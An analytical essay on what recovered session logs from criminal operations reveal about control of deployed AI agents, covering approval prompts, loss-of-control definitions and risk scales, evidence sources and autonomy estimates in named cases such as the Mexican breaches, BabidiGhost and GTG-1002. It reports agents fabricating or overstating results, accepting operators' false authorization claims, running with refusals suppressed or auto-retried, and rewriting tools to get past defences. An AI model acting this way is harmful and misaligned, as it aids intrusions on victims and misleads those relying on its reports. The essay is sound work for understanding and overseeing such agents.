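# What criminals' AI agents show about losing control of deployed agents

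## Agents, operators and the meaning of loss of control

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, to take many steps towards a goal without a person dictating each one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and book travel. Since 2025, criminals have also used them to break into computers and extort money, and security researchers have recovered logs from some of those operations. The logs show agents acting on real systems with nobody approving their commands, so they bear on whether people can keep control of the agents they deploy, for crime or any other purpose.

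### The loop, the framework and the approval step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. When a user types a request, software combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools to form a longer text, the prompt. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

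The model only produces text. The software around it, called the agent framework or "harness", turns some of that text into actions. The framework gives the model its terminal, its memory and a channel to the operator, the person or group that runs the agent and sets its task. The framework also contains many of the limits on the agent. Codex puts a message near the start of the prompt that lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when it should ask permission. Its sandbox, an isolated part of the machine, covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools the user adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. When a session grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, so an instruction from hours earlier may reach the model only in condensed form. A session log is a stored record of the prompts, reasoning, commands and results. Most of what outsiders know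 about how criminals' agents work internally comes from such logs.

A framework can require a person to approve a command that the model requests before the command runs. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users get tired of such prompts and stop reading what they approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They can also turn off every prompt with one setting, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Unattended mode is any setting in which the agent runs commands without asking a person.

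The approval step offers limited protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. An experiment in the same article provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt for a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would. Anthropic was also arguing for a replacement, "auto mode", in which a second program screens each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Since August 14, 2026, it has been the default for new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans. It runs largely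 unattended because actions that pass the screen don't need the user's approval. When the screen blocks an action, Claude may ask the user to approve it, and after repeated blocks Claude Code returns to manual approval. The bypass setting has neither the screen nor the prompts.

### What the operator wanted

Operator intent is what the operator wanted the agent to do and not do, as far as the operator's instructions, settings, aims and reactions show it. Operators rarely write it out in full. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that help show why. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to them. Under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the person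 probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Literal obedience is dangerous and full delegation leaves the decisions to the system, so useful agents fall somewhere in between. The further an agent departs from its literal orders, the harder it is to predict.

An operator who asks an agent to fix a fault without saying how gives it delegated discretion, and using that discretion is not overreach. Overreach is an action outside what the operator asked for or would have accepted. The definition includes what the operator would have accepted because nobody spells out every step. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions did not spell out. Read literally,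 that would include nearly every agent. Tuquero gives the example of a man who told his assistant to book a gym class in August 2026. The agent booked classes weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow, pushed a stranger off a waitlist and moved its user up a place. The stranger lost out in any case, but whether the agent overreached depends on what the man would have accepted.

Anthropic tried to measure something close to this. A model graded sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, scoring how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, these figures are not rates for ordinary use. They may also include actions that the user would have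 welcomed.

Lawyers need the same distinction, because the main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires that a defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) separates three situations. If the operator orders a break-in, the agent is a tool. If the operator gives a vague order to an agent known to be good at hacking, the question is whether the intrusion was foreseeable, and someone who deliberately avoided finding out may still count as knowing. If neither developer nor operator could have expected the intrusion, criminal intent is hard to prove, though ignored warnings or disabled safety controls would count against the operator. As of July 2026, the firm knew of no criminal case under the act about autonomous hacking by an agent. The second situation also makes loss of control hard to judge, because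 a criminal who switches off every approval prompt and types a one-line goal may not have wanted everything the agent did, but accepted a wide range of possible actions.

### Two senses of loss of control

In the broad sense, loss of control means an agent acts against its operator's intent and nobody stops it in time. In the strict sense, it means nobody, including the operator, can reliably stop or correct the agent. Public debate does not consistently distinguish the two senses.

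The strict sense is close to the definitions used by regulators and scientific panels. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) presents two of these. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control means that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report sets a more demanding test, under which systems are outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The European wording also covers cases where people might still recover control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no consensus in the literature and proposed three degrees: deviation, which is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which is very damaging but containable at a cost; and "strict" loss of control, which means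 harm as severe and permanent as human extinction. Their "strict" is far narrower than the strict sense here, which a single agent on a single network could meet if nobody were able to shut it down.

At the other end, a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss-of-control scenarios to include a system merely operating beyond its intended scope, according to the text reproduced by Stix and colleagues. The gym booking might well qualify. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) also uses the broad sense. It reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, in which AI systems escaped users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. The count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which gathers transcripts users have shared in public. The summary of *Signals in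 the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) credits the observatory with hundreds of real-world incidents, but also says that the researchers could not test their own detection methods on real incidents because nobody had confirmed any. Both statements can be true if the first uses the broad sense and the second uses something much closer to the strict one.

An operator can lose control in either sense without the agent resisting. Bollinger and colleagues point out that as an agent proves useful, people review its work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

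Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant. Uuk and colleagues take the point of view of the developer, the company that made the model. When a criminal uses a model to help with a burglary, the model acts against its developer's wishes but does exactly what its operator wanted. The victim may also be unable to stop the agent. But as long as the burglar can end the session, the agent is still under the burglar's control in the strict sense.

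### A scale for incidents

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control as an operator's inability to prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. It adapts the warning methods of intelligence agencies into a six-level scale for such events, the Loss of Control Risk Schema. It also lists seven warning signs: scheming (covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply), manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization (competently pursuing the wrong objective in a new situation) and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

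| Level | What places events there |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; the behaviour remains sporadic |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together in one system; or sporadic behaviour that becomes more frequent or sophisticated |
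| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm; or systems that act outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale; or a system has pursued misaligned goals by itself, with effects cascading through critical infrastructure |

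Only Level 5 clearly describes loss of control in the strict sense. The boundaries between the lower levels are loose. It is unclear from the wording whether Level 4 requires all of its first four conditions or any one of them, and the Institute for Security and Technology's own use of the schema has not settled this. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts that summer's test incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2, because the behaviour had reached real systems and converged on one indicator, unauthorized acquisition of resources. Yet it lists three indicators for one of the incidents, enough to put that incident at Level 3 at least, and arguably Level 4, under the table. A level is best read as the Institute's judgement about the general state of risk.

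Criminal cases also fit the schema badly because an agent can meet the indicators while following orders. An extortion agent, for example, deceives people and takes credentials because its operator told it to. Someone who checked the indicators without asking about orders could rate an entirely obedient agent at Level 4.

### Why look at criminals

A criminal operator is anyone who knowingly uses an agent to enter computers or take data without the owners' permission, or to extort money, whether or not they have been convicted. This definition excludes hired security testers and companies whose agents go beyond their limits during a test. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists financially motivated criminals, politically motivated individuals and suspected state-sponsored groups among those Anthropic caught misusing Claude.

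State-linked intruders belong in the comparison because they run the same kind of software on victims who have not agreed to it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a framework built around Claude that moved from reconnaissance through to data theft under human supervision. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) remarks of this Chinese operation that state hackers had the advantage long before AI. Their success is therefore weaker evidence of an agent's abilities than the same success by a lone thief, so such cases should always be labelled "state-linked".

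The first reason to study these operators is that they remove the approval step. The security company CloudSEK found one who ran several coding agents at once with every approval disabled and assigned their tasks by chat message. In August 2025, Anthropic had already described an extortionist who had confirmations switched off. But lawful users differ only in degree, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start with approvals bypassed.

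Criminals can also pick whichever model refuses the fewest requests, and Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* records one who replaced a censored model with an uncensored version. This difference from office use is limited, because the hackers in the Talos material mostly used closed commercial models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Much of the evidence therefore concerns the same products that offices use.

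Probably the best reason to study criminals' agents is that their targets are real. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a researcher who watched one person break into the websites of more than 100 companies over a couple of weeks. Laboratory work has no equivalent. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control and called the overall case "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real deployments, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers could ever run a test that did for the most dangerous behaviours. Criminals are not held back by such concerns, and they have no compliance department to require the permission lists, oversight and records that Alston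 & Bird recommend to companies, so their agents show what happens when those are missing.

A criminal's agent is meant to do harm, so harm alone doesn't show that its operator lost control. If the agent steals a database, it may only have done what the operator ordered. A writer in The National Interest (2026) complained that describing models as out of control in the OpenAI test incident hides the human decisions to lower the safety limits and to supply the tool that reached the internet. The complaint is even stronger when a thief removed the limits on purpose. An agent can still go beyond what a reckless operator wanted, but the evidence for this has to come from differences between what the operator ordered and what the agent did.

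Six questions apply to any reported incident. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. Is the record sound? A session log, a victim's reconstruction and a criminal's boast deserve different degrees of trust.
2. How much did the agent do by itself? If a person chose every step, the case is about that person.
3. What did the operator want, what did he leave open, and did the agent go outside both?
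4. Who suffered harm that the operator did not seek? Such collateral damage can fall on the target or on strangers, and it can come from overreach or from an operator who did not care.
5. Could anyone have stopped the agent, and did anyone do so in time? Loss of control in the broad sense turns on the second half of this question, and in the strict sense on the first.
6. Would the same failure occur in lawful use? That depends on what the two settings have in common, and on the denominator, the number of runs or deployments among which the reported incidents occurred.

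## Where the record comes from and how far to trust it

Most public evidence about criminals' agents comes from servers that operators left open, logs that the owner of a hijacked machine copied, decoy systems, AI companies' account data and investigations of victims' computers. These sources cover different parts of an attack. A session log usually contains the operator's orders but rarely shows what happened to the stolen data. A victim's computer may hold every command the intruder ran without any of the orders that led to them.

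### Open servers and hijacked machines

The operator whom CloudSEK investigated in July 2026 had left his entire home folder open to anyone on the internet. The researchers catalogued 142,262 files, including agent transcripts, command history and stolen data, and copied them for study. The server has since gone offline, so the findings rest on that copy. CloudSEK classified each named target by whether the files contained data the operator had actually retrieved, and disregarded his own claims of success in the files. His notes rated three machines as confirmed high risk, for example, though none of his tests on them had worked. Most of the cryptocurrency wallet keys in the folder came from the unprotected database of an unrelated phishing gang, so simply counting keys would have credited him and his agents with hundreds of the gang's thefts.

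The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes a similar find from April 2026, an open server with more than 13,000 files from an operation that scanned millions of websites for a known flaw and harvested passwords and keys. A file of "confirmed hits" listed more than 900 companies. The operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw, another agent framework, but the transcripts mostly show Claude Code reading the scanner's code, troubleshooting it and writing documentation. The scanner, an automated pipeline, attacked the websites and sent each hit to the operator's phone. The 900 compromises are therefore a measure of what the scanner did, though an agent helped to maintain it. The DFIR Report describes three victims in detail but could not establish how the intruder got into two of them.

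The third recovery came from the owner of a hijacked server. In June 2026, the owner copied the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine and gave it to OALABS, the research group of the company OpenAnalysis. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the folder contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, with the attacker's prompts, the models' reasoning and the tools they used. Outsiders rarely get a closer view of an agent at work, but the logs cover only what passed through the agents. If the attacker sold stolen data through a separate chat program, the logs would not show the sale.

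### The Cisco Talos prompt logs

Coding agents store their prompts in files on the computers where they run. For a study published in August 2026, Cisco Talos gathered these files from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, told Axios that the operators had exposed the files through their own security mistakes. The researchers call the corpus "significant" but don't say how many operators or sessions it covers.

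The researchers sorted the activity into three categories. Some operators used AI to write malicious code, others used it to expand criminal operations such as fraud, and a third group used it to look for security flaws, often for the bounties companies pay to people who report them. Some people in the third group were probably working lawfully. One workspace listed the systems that a private bounty scheme allowed its user to test, and the researchers took the user for a legitimate professional. In other cases they could not tell whether the claimed permission was real. Because the corpus includes criminals, testers and people somewhere in between, it can't be used to estimate crime rates.

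The evidence also varies from case to case. For a French-speaking operator who collected data from 54 targets, the researchers had standing instructions, tools and output, but no conversations. Another operator secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines, with up to 582 miners connected at once. His conversations show an AI model repairing his servers, but they do not connect it to the mining software. He also discussed having several AI workers take orders from his phone, but the researchers found no sign that this system ever ran. A reader who saw only the plan and the mining records could easily mistake them for evidence that AI ran the mining.

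Cisco Talos concludes that an operator's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for him. One man who barely understood programming used a model to build a tool that floods websites with traffic. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but he depended on the model for every repair, and its replies included more objections as his purpose became clear. A junior security tester had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. More capable operators built a toolkit called Hephaestus, which divided attacks among more than a dozen specialized agents and broke into a series of organizations, mainly in Southeast Asia. The pattern is plausible, but the researchers judged skill largely from the same prompts and tools they used to judge results, so an operator whose project failed may look less skilled for that reason alone.

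A recovered log can also be authentic and still contain falsehoods. In five sessions about a bulk-mail operation, the agent objected that the recipients had never signed up, and the operator claimed without proof that they were former users of his site. The agent accepted this and invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers. Later, a report from the system it had built listed all 2,050 sent messages as delivered, which the operator himself found implausible. Logs are good evidence of what an agent wrote and what the computer returned, but much weaker evidence that the operator or the agent was telling the truth, especially since operators have a reason to lie to a model that might refuse them.

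### Decoys and victims' computers

Decoy systems don't depend on an operator's mistakes in the same way. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up a decoy that accepted remote logins. Its responses contained instructions that an AI model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. They also used timing to separate agents from other attackers. In about three months, ending in January 2025, they recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 possible AI agents, about one per million attempts.

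That is one of the few real denominators in this field, but it is old and narrow. The trial ended before any of the cases above. A decoy for remote logins would miss an operation like the Bissa scanner, which attacks websites, and an agent that ignored the planted text might escape notice. The number of attempts is also not the number of attackers, since one script can make thousands of attempts. The project's public page, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, had counted 16.6 million interactions by June 2026, but that isn't a count of attackers either.

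A decoy normally records what an agent does but not the instructions it was given. Occasionally an attacker sets up an agent on the decoy itself, and the decoy's owner can then see both. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes decoy AI servers on which an intruder configured Strix, an autonomous security-testing agent, for use against outsiders.

Investigators examining a real victim's computer often have less evidence. SecuriTricks' *Untangling a Linux Incident With an OpenAI Twist* (2026) summarizes a case in which several intruders were active on one machine when its legitimate user asked Codex to help remove them. Codex's commands resembled an attacker's and set off security alerts. The monitoring software was installed only partway through the compromise, so part of the history was missing. In such a case, it may be hard to tell whether an agent ran a given command, harder to tell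 whose agent it was, and harder still to tell what its operator had asked for.

### What AI companies can see

An AI company sees the prompts sent to its models and the tool results returned to them, even when the criminals using them never left a server open. Anthropic could follow the state-linked espionage campaign of 2025 this way. But a company sees only activity on its own models, and the account holder may not be the person using the account. According to Axios, some operators in the Talos material appeared to be using accounts and access keys stolen from companies.

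AI companies also cannot watch a model that runs on the criminal's own hardware. Agent frameworks can still store logs, whichever model they use, and Cisco Talos recovered the working diary of an agent whose operator had switched to an uncensored model. The company has no copy, however, so investigators cannot check the operator's files against a second record. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a commentary on the OALABS case, overstates the loss when it says that an attacker who uses a self-hosted model "leaves nothing".

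*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) contains the largest published set of account data. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because investigators had enough detail about them. Anthropic summarized what each account had done and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to write malware and 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

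Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model could contribute and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also see more people asking for help with live operations inside networks, which is evidence of a real change. Claude graded the users' technical skill, but removing that grade left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged.

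Their results seem to conflict with the Talos finding about skill, but the two studies measure different outcomes. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The risk score reflects what people asked for and the harm that could follow, whereas the Talos researchers looked at whether the resulting tools worked and their owners could maintain them, and a novice can request many techniques and still end up with a broken tool.

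The 832 accounts have a more basic limitation as evidence about control, because the ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack by itself. The state-linked group from 2025 received the maximum score of 100, yet its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in having software that let Claude carry out much of the work. Four fifths of the 832 users had misused Claude Code, but that figure does not show how many let it run unattended.

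### Which way the record leans

Careless operators are over-represented in recovered logs, because careful ones secure their servers and delete their files. This probably makes criminals look less competent than they are. It may also make their agents look less supervised, since somebody who leaves a home folder open to the internet is unlikely to read every command. Account data only partly correct for this, because they also omit operators who avoid detection, and companies choose which cases to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones the company has found.

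Most of the investigators have a commercial interest in what they report. Security vendors gain customers when attacks sound new and frightening, and an AI company that reports misuse of its own model also advertises its vigilance. The security company Sysdig presented JadePuffer, an extortion attack of June 2026, as the first agentic ransomware. CyberScoop noted that the agent had not done every step, and Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, stressed that a person still directed it. Scholes was writing for Expel, which is also a security company, so commercial interest doesn't always lead to alarmism. The details in these reports are often less alarming than the headlines. CloudSEK, for instance, found that the operator it investigated had run his most exotic project, a control system hidden on a blockchain, only on his own machine.

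Published accounts also often omit the agent's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and quote only a few typed requests. This can make an agent that followed its instructions appear to have exceeded them. A Russian-speaking fraudster in the Talos material had stored a claim in the model's memory that all his targets were approved, so it applied to every later session without his retyping it. Someone who read only his messages might conclude that the agent had decided by itself to attack a stranger.

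Finally, almost no report gives the total number of agents that criminals ran, and any prediction about lawful use would need that denominator. Knowing how many accounts Anthropic banned would help a little, but it would not show how many agents ran without incident.

### Checking a new report

Five checks catch most of these problems:

1. How did the material reach the investigators, and whose activity does it contain?
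2. Which claims rest on computer output or retrieved data, and which on the word of the operator or the agent?
3. Did the investigators have whole sessions and the standing instructions, or only excerpts?
4. What does the publisher stand to gain, and has a victim, a court or a competitor confirmed the main facts?
5. Out of how many agents, sessions or attackers do the reported events come?

The OALABS case does well on the first check, but its logs appear to mix the attacker's sessions with those of one of his victims. The attacker broke into a software developer's server on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later copied the developer's whole Claude Code setup, including old sessions, to another machine. The logs indicate that both men used the same installation. OALABS separated their work by putting the sessions in chronological order, using an analysis tool that Claude had written. OALABS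 gives the same figure, more than 1,000, for all the sessions it collected and for the attacker's alone, so the exact number of his sessions is uncertain.

The record looks reliable on the break-ins but not on the profits. Session logs, tools and other files document breaches of at least 14 companies. Claude wrote a report on each successful target and estimated what the stolen data might be worth, but those figures are a model's guesses. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* notes that the logs don't confirm that the attacker made any money. The attacker's own statements are even less trustworthy, because he presented the break-ins to the models as authorized security tests.

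The sessions were unusually complete, which satisfies most of the third check. The logs contain only ten policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex, but this widely repeated number counts formal policy blocks and leaves out the models' ordinary refusals. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that Codex also turned down several requests, including one to scan live targets without authorization.

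One of the OALABS researchers argues in the report against stricter limits on models, and says current limits already obstruct his work as a reverse engineer. This personal interest is a reason to read the policy advice with some caution, though it has little bearing on the forensic findings. Help Net Security mentions no confirmation from the 14 companies.

The case fails the last check, as nearly all do. It concerns one man, whom the researchers believe to be young and based in Addis Ababa, and who carelessly had Claude edit his résumé in the same installation. Nobody knows how many people with similar skills tried the same thing and failed. His logs are good evidence that an inexperienced person could use models that were already a generation old to break into companies. They also show that he often gave Claude instructions as vague as "recon this" and left it to work out the rest.

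## How much the agent did by itself

An order as short as "recon this" leaves almost everything to the agent, but the person who typed it may still be reading each result and typing the next order a minute later. Before attributing a decision to an agent, an investigator has to rule out that a person made it or scripted it beforehand. The useful evidence is the number of human messages per action, the timing, how the attacker's side recovers from errors, and the approval settings, though any one of them can mislead on its own.

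### Agent, person or script

Message counts are the most direct evidence of how much an agent did by itself. If a session log contains one order from the operator followed by forty commands from the agent, the operator cannot have dictated all forty. A large number of operator messages is weaker evidence that the operator made the decisions, because someone who types "continue" forty times may have decided very little.

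Timing can rule out a person typing the commands, since nobody types several different commands a second. But a script can send them that fast, and criminals were using automated scanners long before they had agents.

Repairs made during an attack help rule out an ordinary script. When a step fails in a way its author didn't foresee, a script stops or repeats the same attempt, while a model can read the error message and change the part that caused it. In the JadePuffer extortion case, according to PCrisk's *AI Agents Are Now Running Cyberattacks Unsupervised*, the agent corrected a failed login in 31 seconds, which Sysdig took as a sign of a model at work. Someone could still have pasted the error into a chat window and asked for a fix, so only the message record can settle whether a person was involved.

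Approval settings show what the agent was free to do, but not how closely the operator supervised it. Even in unattended mode, the operator may have been watching the screen, ready to interrupt. If the agent did need approval, he may have approved everything, as most of the paid testers did in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment. An operation can also be large even when its agents need approval. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals whose AI workflows required human approval and who targeted an estimated 62 organizations.

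### Prompts and commands in the Mexican breaches

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 broke into nine Mexican government organizations. The company Gambit Security found the attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* gives the main figures from Gambit's technical report of April 2026. The investigators recovered 1,088 prompts, which led the AI to execute 5,317 commands, or about 4.9 per prompt, in 34 sessions on live victim systems. An average session contained 32 prompts and 156 commands.

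Gambit also attributes about 75% of the remote commands in the intrusion to Claude Code. This percentage gives a harmless file listing the same weight as the theft of a database, so it measures activity better than responsibility. A person or other tools may have run the remaining quarter.

The attacker also used a 17,550-line Python program to send stolen server data to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which returned 2,597 reports on 305 servers. This saved a lot of reading, but from VPNCentral's description it appears to have been a fixed pipeline in which the model analysed whatever the program sent it. Counting those reports among the agent's actions would make the campaign look more autonomous than it was.

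The logs also show human work that a ratio doesn't measure. The attacker told Claude that the break-in was part of a bug bounty. Claude objected when the attacker added instructions to delete logs and hide the command history, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The attacker was active between Claude's initial resistance and the running of commands on a live tax authority server, a period that the security company SOCRadar, based on Gambit's report, puts at roughly 40 minutes.

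Later the agent seems to have taken more initiative. According to VPNCentral, Gambit's leaders told Dark Reading that an AI system went beyond checking a set of stolen credentials and began listing accounts and trying other ways in. The account is second-hand, but it describes a step that nobody had requested, which a count of commands cannot show.

Gambit's April report describes a single attacker. A month earlier, Dark Reading had reported that Gambit believed a small group, probably fewer than five people, was responsible. The number of attackers doesn't affect the 4.9, but it matters a lot for the popular claim that AI let one person do the work of a team.

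### BabidiGhost and a different kind of count

BabidiGhost is SOCRadar's name for a French-speaking criminal who used the agent framework Hermes with a modified setup that suppressed most of the model's refusals. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarizes SOCRadar's first report on him. Over nine days in November 2026, he typed 1,801 orders, and the agent sent its model 5,779 requests, about 3.2 per order.

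The two ratios measure different things, so they don't show that the agent in Mexico was 50% more autonomous. In the loop that Bolin describes, every step takes a new request to the model. An order to list the files in a folder therefore normally takes one command but two requests, one to produce the command and one to produce the answer.

| | Mexican breaches | BabidiGhost, nine days |
|---|---|---|
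| Human messages | 1,088 prompts | 1,801 orders |
| Activity counted | 5,317 commands executed | 5,779 requests to the model |
| Ratio | 4.9 commands per prompt | 3.2 requests per order |
| What the count may miss or inflate | May omit steps outside the victims' systems | May include repeats of refused requests |

If the last request in every BabidiGhost order returned a plain answer and each earlier request produced exactly one command, 3.2 requests per order would mean about 2.2 commands. On the same assumptions, the 4.9 commands in Mexico would have needed 5.9 requests. But one request can produce several commands, which would raise the BabidiGhost figure. His setup also included a program that retried requests after the model refused, so some of the 5,779 requests may have produced no new action. An accurate conversion would require the full logs.

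Both averages are low for software that can make hundreds of tool calls from one order. BabidiGhost typed about 200 orders a day, or one every five minutes over a sixteen-hour day. He rarely left the agent alone for long, but he left the technical work to it. Faisal (2026), in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, quotes one order in translation: "Make me 13 files of 1,000 full records with IBAN, nice and tidy." The agent wrote the scanners, the attack code and the scripts that carried off the data. When blocked by a defence, it rewrote its tools and changed tactics without being told to. According to ThreatRoundup, its operator could not find his own output files.

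SOCRadar examined 14 of more than 50 targets in depth and found that two had been breached, three had been partly breached, four had resisted, and in five the agent had only gathered information. A cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts. An agent can evidently keep inventing new attempts for a long time without succeeding, and the failed attempts still count as activity.

An average also doesn't show how the work was distributed. BabidiGhost's 1,801 messages included idle questions, such as whether the agent had any cryptocurrency keys in memory, and these lower the ratio. The longest stretch of work between two human messages and the median number of steps per order would be better measures of how far the agent could go unsupervised.

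Ratios are an even worse measure of scale, since one command can start a script that runs for days. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), based on a second server, reports that the agent took over 1,093 installations of Metabase, a program companies use to view their databases, in four weeks. The agent had targeted 19,979 of them, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026), which gives a success rate of about 5.5%. Scripts that the agent had written probably did most of the repetitive work, and the recorded bill for the model was about $27.

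The second server also showed that the operator was still typing orders on November 25. After the first report, the operation had seemed to stop on November 14, when the model provider revoked the agent's access key. The campaign had begun by October 16, and the 3.2 figure covers nine days of it. SOCRadar found that the agent had fabricated results at least once, and therefore counted only the damage that other evidence supported.

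### The 80 to 90% claim

The best-known figure for an agent's autonomy comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. The group behind the campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state, targeted roughly 30 organizations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

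Anthropic bases the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, at several a second. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggests that Claude was sorting through stolen material and not explaining things to a person. This is good evidence that nobody dictated the individual steps. But it doesn't yield a percentage, and the report includes no calculation that would let a reader check the estimate.

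The unit is also unclear. Claude's share is of "tactical work", while the humans' 10 to 20% is of "total effort", which includes choosing a target, though tactical work arguably does not. In one of the report's two timed examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the low ends of these ranges go together and the high ends go together, the operator contributed about 3 to 5% of the working time, well below 10%. Conventional software did some of the remaining work, because the group's framework tracked the attack, moved it from phase to phase and combined the results.

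People had a much larger share of the important decisions than of the hands-on work. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorized the use of stolen credentials to spread inside a network, and made the final decision about which data to take. Claude worked out how to carry out these decisions and which credentials opened which systems. An operator who made these decisions could have stopped any intrusion at several stages.

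Some harmful steps came before the operator's decision points. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account and downloaded the results "to local system" before the operator reviewed its findings and approved what to exfiltrate. If "local" means a machine inside the victim's network, the data had not yet left, but Claude had still created the account.

It is hard to tell how carefully the operators reviewed Claude's work before approving it. The Wall Street Journal reported that they typed brief comments such as "yes, continue", and sometimes asked Claude whether it was sure because something didn't look right. They had reason to ask, because Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries. The group had to check every result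 Claude claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If people did this checking outside Claude, Anthropic could not have seen it, and humans did a larger share of the work than Anthropic estimated.

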